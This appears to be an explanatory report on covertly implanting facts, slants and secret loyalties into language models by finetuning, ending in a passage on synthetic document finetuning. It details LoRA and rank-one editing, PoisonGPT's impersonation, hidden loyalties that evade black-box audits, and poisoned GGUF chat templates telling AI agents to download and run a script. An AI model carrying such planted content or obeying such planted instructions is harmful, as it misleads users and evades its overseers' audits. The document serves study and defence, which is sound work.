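# Covert insertion of knowledge into language models by finetuning: methods, detection and provenance

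## What covert implantation is and who could do it

Covert implantation means deliberately finetuning or editing specific content into a language model without telling the people who use or deploy it. The content might be a false fact, a preference for one company's product or loyalty to a politician. Inserting it requires some training text and either a copy of the model or an account with a service that retrains models for customers, and both are easy to get. Companies publish capable models for anyone to download, and other companies build products on them. Users of those products rarely have any record of what was done to the model in between.

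### Weights, finetuning and adapters

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the units after it. A large model has billions of them. A training program sets the weights, not an engineer. It runs text through the model, measures the error in each prediction and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Knowledge learned this way is not stored in a place that a reader can look up, so someone who opens the file of weights cannot tell by reading it whether the model will name the right capital of Australia.

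Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Finetuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Different organisations sometimes carry out the two stages, so the party that finetunes a model may have had no part in building it.

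Full finetuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA leaves each chosen table W₀ as it is and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and the dimension they share, r, is the rank of the correction. In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues used, a square table with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 2, B and A together hold about 49,000, and training changes only those. In one GPT-3 setup, the file a finetuner had to save shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

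That small file is the LoRA adapter. Its maker can distribute it separately, to be loaded alongside the original model, or permanently add BA to W₀. Merging produces an ordinary model file the same size as the original. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers choose between the two with a single setting.

Despite its small size, a LoRA adapter learned as well as full finetuning on small and medium datasets in *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines. It fell behind only when the data exceeded what it could hold. Even at rank 1, the minimum, an adapter for Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has about 3 million numbers to adjust. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200 of computing.

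### Why one belief can change while the rest stays put

"Belief" is shorthand here for a pattern in what a model writes and does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The finetuned model used the wrong temperature both when answering direct questions and when writing code for a smart oven.

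Such a change can stay narrow because finetuning starts from a model that already predicts most text well, so training mostly corrects predictions where the new data contradict what the model learned before. LoRA's structure can also help keep the change narrow. If x stands for the numbers entering a layer, the layer now computes W₀x + BAx. The table A first reduces x to r numbers, and the correction BAx is large only when those numbers are large. They can be large for text about baking and near zero for text about tax law. This separation isn't guaranteed, but a finetuner can encourage it by including ordinary text in the training data.

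In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how little a model's ordinary behaviour need change when it is given a hidden loyalty. They used LoRA to finetune three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models on everyday conversations. This is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give each possible next token (a word or part of a word), averaged using the original model's probabilities. Identical models score zero, and theirs scored below 0.006 nats, which means that the finetuned model gave the original's likely continuations a probability less than one per cent lower on average. Their training penalised departures from the original on this kind of conversation, so the figure shows what a careful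 finetuner can achieve, and a less careful one would probably change the model more.

Side effects do occur. In the experiments behind the LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 8 billion weights kept its unrelated beliefs largely stable, while one with 3 billion changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) describes adapters trained on between one and 3,000 new facts, and performance on a test of truthfulness fell as the number of new facts rose. Political attitudes seem to spread further than isolated facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted answers less as questions moved away from politics, but still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. "General ability almost intact" therefore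 fairly describes the result of one narrow change to a reasonably large model, but not of extensive changes to its beliefs.

### What counts as covert implantation

The definition has three parts: specific content, deliberate insertion and no disclosure.

Covert implantation must add specific content, so the term excludes changes that only make a model generally worse or more compliant. For example, developers have finetuned thousands of open models to switch off safeguards. This may be harmful, but it doesn't teach the models any particular claim or allegiance.

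It is harder to establish from outside whether a behaviour was planted deliberately. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that xAI called the behaviour unintended, but a planted habit could have produced the same answers. Evidence of intent has to come from people and records, because the model's weights contain none.

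Implantation differs from customisation in that it is undisclosed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts hidden loyalties with overt ones, such as directives in a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. A shop assistant bot that recommends its owner's goods is customised if the owner discloses this. The disclosure has to cover the content of the finetuning as well as the fact that it happened. A notice that a company has "finetuned this model for medical advice" is true but inadequate if it leaves out that the training favoured one drug.

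System prompts and retrieved content can also make a product give odd answers, without any change to the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's conversation, usually hidden from the user. Retrieved content is text that the product fetches from the web or a database and adds to the input. Removing the text removes its effect on the model. Slocum and colleagues found that a model given a false fact in a system prompt could act on it in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it under sustained argument, whereas many finetuned falsehoods persisted.

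Implantation also overlaps with some better-known attacks. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in data that someone else will train on, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A secret loyalty is a trained, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. These can occur together, as when poisoned data installs a backdoor that serves a principal. Unlike a backdoor, a false fact implanted by finetuning usually needs no trigger other than a relevant question.

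The inserted content could be of several kinds:

- a false fact, such as the 450°F cake;
- a slanted account, such as policy briefings that lean towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, an example from Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*;
- a product preference, as in the hypothetical case in *ai agents with a specific secret loyalty are more dangerous*, where a manufacturer pays to have an AI agent recommend its drug to doctors over a better one;
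- a political loyalty, such as Lamerton and Roger's models, which encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when this would help one politician.

Banerjee and Aarne consider slant the least worrying form of subversion, because it shows up consistently and evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. Their argument is convincing for a broad political lean, but less so for a slant on one obscure company or court case, which evaluators will find only if they think to ask about it.

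### The chain from developer to user

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a common route in which an author publishes a model and its code on a public platform, a service provider downloads it and finetunes it on private data, and customers then query the result online. What someone could do to the model depends a good deal on their position in this chain.

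| Party | What it can change | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pretraining data, finetuning data, the published weights | All of these, plus every earlier version it kept |
| Finetuning contractor or data supplier | The examples it supplies; the weights too, if it runs the training | Its own data and the version of the model it received |
| Model repository | The files it stores; its uploaders can post altered copies | Weights and descriptions, but not the training behind them |
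| Cloud host | Which weights, adapter and system prompt actually run | The files it runs and, depending on the contract, the traffic |
| Deploying company | System prompt, retrieved content and filters; often the weights | An open model's weights; only the inputs and outputs of a closed one |
| User | The user's own messages | The replies |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that long chains of modification and redistribution make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is responsible. Developers also cannot recall copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. OpenAI was able to withdraw a flawed update of its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot recall copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

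The middle of the chain gets less attention than its ends. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet finetuning data less strictly than pretraining data, and they want extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers. On a repository, anyone can upload an altered model under a plausible name, as happened in the PoisonGPT demonstration in 2023. At the host, an attacker could replace the approved weights with a compromised set, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. Even without an attack, hosting software makes it routine to serve variants of a model. Thinking Machines points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory and run them side by side over the same original weights.

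A company that deploys a closed model can also implant knowledge in it if the provider lets customers finetune the model through an online service, as some do. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by finetuning them on made-up chats. Unlike with open weights, the customer must give the provider the training examples, so the provider has a chance to inspect them.

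### Operators and outsiders

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". This definition covers secret changes that an operator makes to its own product with full authority, as well as unauthorised changes that an outsider makes to someone else's model.

An outsider has to get in through a network intrusion, a recruited employee, a supply contract or a look-alike upload. If the victim becomes suspicious, it will want to find the change and may well have a clean earlier copy for comparison. An operator faces neither problem. Its digital signature proves only that the file is the one it meant to release, and its access logs and approval rules do little against the people who control them. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A junior employee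 who works against the company has an insider's access but, like an outsider, needs to hide.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to try and insiders moderately likely. They leave financially motivated criminals off their main list because, they argue, the technical effort outweighs the expected profit. That seems right for attacks on the most advanced models, which are their subject, but the argument is much weaker for a company that biases its own product. Such a company does not need to break into anything, a small finetune is cheap, and businesses already pay for favourable placement in shops and search results.

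### What an auditor may have to work with

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on access, which comes in four levels:

1. Chat access. The auditor sends text and reads the replies, as any user can. A search that uses only inputs and outputs is a black-box audit.
2. The weights. The auditor can run the model privately without the operator's system prompt or filters, record its activations (the internal numbers it computes while it processes text) and train it further.
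3. The original model, as it was before the finetuning in question. The auditor can run both versions on the same text, or subtract one set of weights from the other, to learn what changed. Researchers call this model diffing.
4. The training data. The auditor can read the examples that produced the change, provided that the set is genuine and complete.

Auditors' access does not always follow the order of these levels. A customer who finetunes a closed model through a provider's service has the training data and chat access but never sees the weights. A company that downloads someone else's finetune has the weights, and can usually download the original model too if the uploader named it truthfully, but must rely on the uploader's description of the data. If an adapter is in a separate file, the auditor can examine the change directly, because BA is exactly the difference between the two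 models. Once the adapter is merged, only someone with the original model can recover the change. Ordinary users have only chat access, and they can seldom tell from a few slanted replies whether the weights, the system prompt or a retrieved page caused the slant.

An auditor's prior suspicions are separate from their access to the model. Lamerton and Roger gave all their auditors the same black-box methods and varied only their background knowledge, from the general idea that models can have hidden objectives up to the name of the politician and the conditions that trigger the behaviour.

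## What has been found in published and deployed models

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security published, as a demonstration, a language model that named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Most of the other evidence from models in real use concerns political censorship in Chinese systems, which is easy to measure but hard to trace to a cause.

### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin started from GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact by model editing, which alters a few weights directly. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model still answered other questions normally.

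Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. As they argue, if the original had passed a safety threshold, the edited copy would have passed too. But a test of toxic language was very unlikely to detect a change to one fact about the moon landing, so the small difference mainly rules out general damage from the editing. A repository's operators could detect the altered fact only by testing for it, and they would have to guess which fact to test.

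Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what the model was, and Mithril moved the model to a page under its own name. By then people had downloaded it over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The original page had carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the change and that its use in a product was unlikely.

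Hugging Face called Mithril's framing an advertisement, since Mithril was about to launch a tool for certifying where models come from. In Hugging Face's view, the exercise showed how little outsiders can learn about training data. The impersonation was the weaker half of the demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin concede that it relies on a user's mistake, and that only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload to the real page. PoisonGPT revealed no new technical weakness, because it combined an already public editing method with a misspelled name. It did give a concrete example of an existing problem, that a person who downloads a model from an unfamiliar source has no general test for a single altered fact. Hugging Face's spokesperson accepted this, telling Vice that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

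### Censorship in deployed Chinese models

Chinese law gives developers a reason to restrict political answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and their providers must prevent illegal content by screening and retraining models. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and the regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

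Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

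*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a high refusal rate reflects only general caution by keeping a request the same and changing its setting to China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to help organise people more readily than requests that merely criticised the government, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not produce these differences. Earlier research found that Chinese censorship of social media similarly tolerates a fair amount of complaint but suppresses attempts to organise.

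The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measured agreement with official narratives. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. For DeepSeek V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives CAISI's figures as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so the Kimi and DeepSeek figures are not comparable. Because CAISI's job includes looking for foreign influence in rival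 countries' models, its findings should be confirmed independently, and the academic studies do this.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to answer.

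All four studies compare finished systems, so none can separate the effects of deliberate finetuning from those of slanted pretraining data. Pan and Xu come closest, finding that the gap between Chinese and other models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions and that a model's origin mattered much more than the language of the question. They infer that Chinese-language training data cannot explain the whole difference, but they describe their study as observational and don't claim to have shown that regulation caused it. They also sent their questions through the developers' online interfaces, where a filter outside the model could have produced some of the refusals.

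### Filters, pretraining and finetuning

There is decent evidence that filters are only part of the explanation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 benchmark study, cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on its outputs. This suggests that training put at least some of the censorship into the model itself. Liu and colleagues also found the difference between Chinese and foreign settings among open-weight models, although their experiments could not fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the surrounding software.

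Slanted pretraining data is a serious alternative explanation to deliberate finetuning. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for it. The researchers searched CulturaX, a large public training dataset, for text from Chinese state-coordinated media and found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites copy the text. A developer who excluded official sites would therefore still collect most of it.

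Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an American open model, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time. They also found that commercial American models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Their audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

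The Llama experiment makes it hard to infer intent from a model's answers. It consisted of further training on a small, chosen set of documents. Someone who wanted to implant a pro-government slant could do much the same thing, but a developer who collected the same articles by accident could end up with a model that answers similarly.

A better design compares a developer's base model, which has only been pretrained, with the chat model the developer finetuned from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of open models. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked the opposite question, to cancel out any habit of picking the first answer.

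The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours China, so zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 for China. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", over one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland". Instructing the model to be neutral weakened the preference but did not remove it.

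This suggests that Qwen's slant came from finetuning, at least on this test. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) studied the internal activations of a Qwen2.5 model instead. They finetuned a second model to reproduce those activations on ordinary prompts, then ranked other prompts by how much the two models still differed. The ranking scored 0.54 for placing prompts related to political censorship near the top, compared with 0.16 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Qwen2.5 therefore seems to process these topics unusually, but the result does not show which stage of training was responsible.

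Alibaba may not have chosen the slant. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their data whether it was a deliberate political aim or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness. Their other results make side effects quite plausible. Finetuning moved the models of all three Western developers, Meta, Google and Mistral, against China, and it seems unlikely that all three intended this. One Chinese model, Yi, also moved against China, and among the four Chinese chat models only Qwen ended up clearly in China's favour. Six of the seven developers' models shifted in the direction one would guess from the developer's nationality, which could be chance in so small a sample. A base model might also have a preference that multiple-choice questions fail to bring out. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where deliberate restrictions are most likely.

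For those topics, the evidence of intent comes from the regulations. If the law requires providers to retrain models that produce prohibited content, and a regulator checks the answers, then deliberate finetuning is the most natural explanation for at least some of the refusals that remain in the weights. Slanted news articles would teach a model to praise the government or leave it ignorant of a protest, but they are unlikely to teach it to apologise and decline to answer. False answers are more ambiguous. Pan and Xu note that a model may invent facts about a dissident simply because censorship has removed that person from its training text.

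Whether such training counts as covert implantation depends on disclosure. The rules are public, but developers reveal little about the finetuning that implements them, and users may not know they are using a Chinese model. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists. They also found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who got that refusal from a travel company's chatbot would be unlikely to guess the reason.

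### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1

The American AI search company Perplexity openly reversed some of this training. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had finetuned to answer questions the original avoided. eWeek reports that experts first identified about 300 topics likely to be censored. Perplexity then built a classifier to find user questions on those topics in several languages, according to TestingCatalog, and trained the model on a dataset made from them. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. The retrained model gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation.

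Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and other language models graded the answers for evasion. It also reports that the new model matched the original on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. These are the company's own evaluations, and calling the result "unbiased", as the company does, is a political judgement as well as a technical one.

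R1 1776 provides some evidence that at least some of the censorship was in the model's weights. Perplexity worked from the published weights, without any filters DeepSeek runs on its own service, and still found evasions to remove. But removing them doesn't show whether pretraining or finetuning caused them, because new training can override an answer whatever its origin.

The project also shows that a company can change the answers of a 671-billion-weight model it did not build on hundreds of political topics while the model's benchmark scores stay level. Perplexity announced the change, but another company could use the same procedure on different topics and describe the result as a general improvement, and the benchmark scores would not reveal what had changed.

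### What scans of model repositories can find

Attackers do use model repositories, though the attacks discovered there so far have been of a different kind. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower than the title suggests, since one person can download a model several times.

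All five were GGUF files, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the weights and a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model processes. An account called Mir2k hid a Windows trojan in two models, after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software does not read. The account later altered the templates so that the models' output would ask users to run a command that started the trojan. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had templates that inserted a false instruction telling AI agents to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the Mir2k models and notes that copies from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the altered template.

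In each case the attacker used the parts of the file around the weights. A scanner can detect this without running the model, either by calculating where the weights should end and flagging anything beyond that point, or by searching a template for suspicious instructions. These checks cannot detect a false fact, because inserting one only changes the weights slightly and leaves the file valid. Düzgün also provides a tool that rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights. Using it on PoisonGPT would remove any malware but not the false claim that Gagarin went to the moon.

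Comparing files does not solve this either. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that all five repositories were offline by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distribution service. KIberblick identified the file because its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, matched that of a known malicious file. Nobody has a list of hashes for models with implanted knowledge. A hash that differs from the original model's is little evidence of implanted knowledge, because every benign finetune also has a different hash.

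The figure of five in 3.27 million covers only certain kinds of tampered file, so it can't be used to estimate how many models contain false or slanted content. To look for such content, someone would have to run each model and ask it questions without knowing which subjects to ask about.

Attackers have also used the misspelled-name trick outside demonstrations. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a file that installed software for stealing data. The page showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) puts the figure at about 244,000 within 18 hours, but notes a suspicion that the attackers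 had inflated it to make the page look trustworthy. Even so, the repository became one of the site's top trending models, which suggests that impersonation can also reach people who haven't mistyped a name. It delivered ordinary malware, and no one has reported that it contained false knowledge.

### Slanted answers from prompts and web searches

A chatbot can also begin to give slanted answers without any change to its weights. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One example in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which told the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. The company admitted that someone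 had circumvented its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, and has since published Grok's system prompts.

This was a hidden change to a widely used product, apparently made by someone with inside access. Users noticed it within hours because the instruction affected conversations about other subjects. The change would probably have attracted much less attention if someone had finetuned the same opinion into the weights and trained the model to express it only when relevant. Because a prompt is readable text, xAI could also find the instruction, delete it and publish the rest. It could not have removed an opinion from the weights in the same way.

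Chatbots can also pick up propaganda through web search, which most popular ones now use before they answer. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six of them with 30 questions about 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread. Each story appeared once in a neutral question and once in a question that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often.

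When a chatbot repeats something it found by searching, it often names the source. In a NewsGuard example, Microsoft's Copilot cited a website from a network of fake news sites to support a false claim about a petition in Taiwan. A reader can follow such a link and judge the page, and the error may disappear once the page is gone, whereas implanted knowledge comes without a link. But a missing source doesn't prove that a claim came from the weights. NPR mentions a study of Google's AI summaries in which about one factual claim in nine had no support in the sources cited. A more reliable check is to run the model without search or a system prompt and see whether the slant remains. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open model, but users of a closed product usually cannot.

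### The lack of confirmed attacks by outsiders

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an outsider finetuning false content into a model that people then used. PoisonGPT contained a false fact, but its makers announced it and doubt that it fooled anyone. The Privacy Filter lookalike came from a real attacker, but it carried malware. The developers of the Chinese models probably inserted the content themselves, under legal pressure.

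A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that covert insertion doesn't happen, because it would be hard to discover. Language models often make factual mistakes, and a user who notices a planted one will most likely assume it is another ordinary error. Repository scanners don't check for false beliefs. Even an investigator who found a suspicious pattern of answers would seldom have the records or confession needed to show that someone had planted it.

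Suppose, for illustration, that ten models with implanted falsehoods are in use, and that each has a 5% chance of leading to a confirmed public report. If the cases are independent, the chance of no reports is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, as might be true of crude malware, the chance of no reports would be about 0.1%. A lack of reports would then be evidence against such models being in use, but for implanted knowledge, 5% seems closer to the truth.

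There is still some reason to think that attacks by outsiders are rare. The attackers caught on Hugging Face wanted to take over computers or steal data, which makes money much faster than planting a false belief in someone else's chatbot. This reasoning hardly applies to states, and even less to companies that finetune their own products, which have other motives and don't need to upload anything under a false name.

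## Experiments that implant false facts

Researchers have implanted false facts in language models in many controlled experiments. Unlike investigators of released models, they know exactly what they inserted and can compare the altered model with the original. They use two main methods. Model editing calculates a small change to the weights that replaces one association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on thousands of machine-generated documents written as if the new claim were true. Editing came first and needs much less computation, but in the most thorough comparison so far, only SDF produced false beliefs that models both used in their reasoning and kept when challenged.

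### Editing a single association

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and part of each layer is a pair of weight tables with a simple function between them. Model editing treats the second table, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters W when the model has just read a subject, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake". The value v = Wk is the list that comes out, and it pushes the later layers towards an answer, here 350°F. An editor first searches for a different value, v₂, that pushes them towards 450°F, and then needs a new table that returns v₂ for the same key:

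W′ = W + (v₂ − Wk)cᵀ / (cᵀk)

Here c is another list of numbers, and cᵀk multiplies c and k entry by entry and adds the results. Applying the new table to k cancels cᵀk and leaves W′k = Wk + v₂ − Wk = v₂, as intended. For any other key q, the output changes in proportion to cᵀq, so the editor chooses c to make cᵀq small for the keys that ordinary text produces. The correction has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter, but it is computed from a formula rather than trained on many examples.

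Mithril made PoisonGPT with ROME (rank-one model editing), a method Meng and colleagues published in 2022. AlphaEdit, a later method by Fang and colleagues, protects facts outside the edit more strictly than ROME does. It collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same and allows only weight changes that have practically no effect on that knowledge.

### Early studies of editing as an attack

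Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested three methods of inserting false claims into five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used ROME to edit common-knowledge falsehoods, such as that vaccines contain microchips, into Llama 3. The model then gave the false answer to 90% of standard questions, 70% of reworded questions and 72% of questions that used a synonym, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". Obscure technical falsehoods were harder to insert, with rates of 52%, 47% and 29% on the same three kinds of question. Results also varied between models. After editing with ROME, Alpaca gave the false answer to only 45% of standard questions, even for common-knowledge claims.

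The method with the highest overall scores, up to 100%, put the false claim in the model's input. This does not change the weights, so an attacker could not use it to release a model that had learned the claim, and the scores are little evidence of how well covert implantation works.

Chen and colleagues also describe a single edit as very stealthy, because it barely affected general knowledge and reasoning. But in their study, inserting one stereotyped sentence about women and mathematics made a model's answers more biased on unrelated questions, including some about race. Someone testing the model for fairness might therefore have suspected an edit that a knowledge test would miss.

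Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used a similar rank-one edit on 1,025 false biomedical claims, changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The edits made the false completion much more probable and the correct one less so, even when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. One edit linked nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to the treatment of high blood sugar, and the model repeated this in several contexts. The model's ability to predict ordinary text did not change. The effect was more modest on a newer model, Llama 3, where edits based on questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36% of its answers.

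Both studies mostly asked the models to repeat the claim or something close to it. Han and colleagues also let the model write freely about each topic, but they scored the text on its similarity to the false statement, and a text can resemble a statement without relying on it. A model that only repeats a wrong number could still do harm if a doctor asks it for a drug's maximum dose. But these tests don't show whether the model would use the wrong number when writing a treatment plan, or keep to it if the doctor objected.

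### Training on documents that presuppose the claim

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published the standard version of SDF in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues built on it. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes supporting evidence and consequences, so that the claim has support where it conflicts with what the model already knows. A language model then lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. Finally, the researchers finetune the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

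Their main experiments finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on one false fact at a time, using a LoRA adapter of rank 64. The training data for each fact consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, and generating all of them cost about $80 with one commercial model or $16 with a cheaper one. Belief in the false claim typically appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

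Slocum and colleagues found that it helped for the documents to state the false claim directly and keep the details consistent, while realism mattered much less. Replacing invented experts with famous real ones made no difference. Putting a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the rest. The model easily identified the notice when asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy. It seems not to have used that ability during training, perhaps because training rewards only predicting the next token, and doubting the text does not help with that.

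In one exception, the training data were conversations in which the system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true, and the model did not believe the claim once the prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

### Three tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth to find out whether a model does more than repeat a claim. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it in its activations like a true claim. They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the best. The 24 false facts fell into four grades of plausibility.

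| Grade | Example of a false claim | What stands against it in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because the model's data end earlier |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
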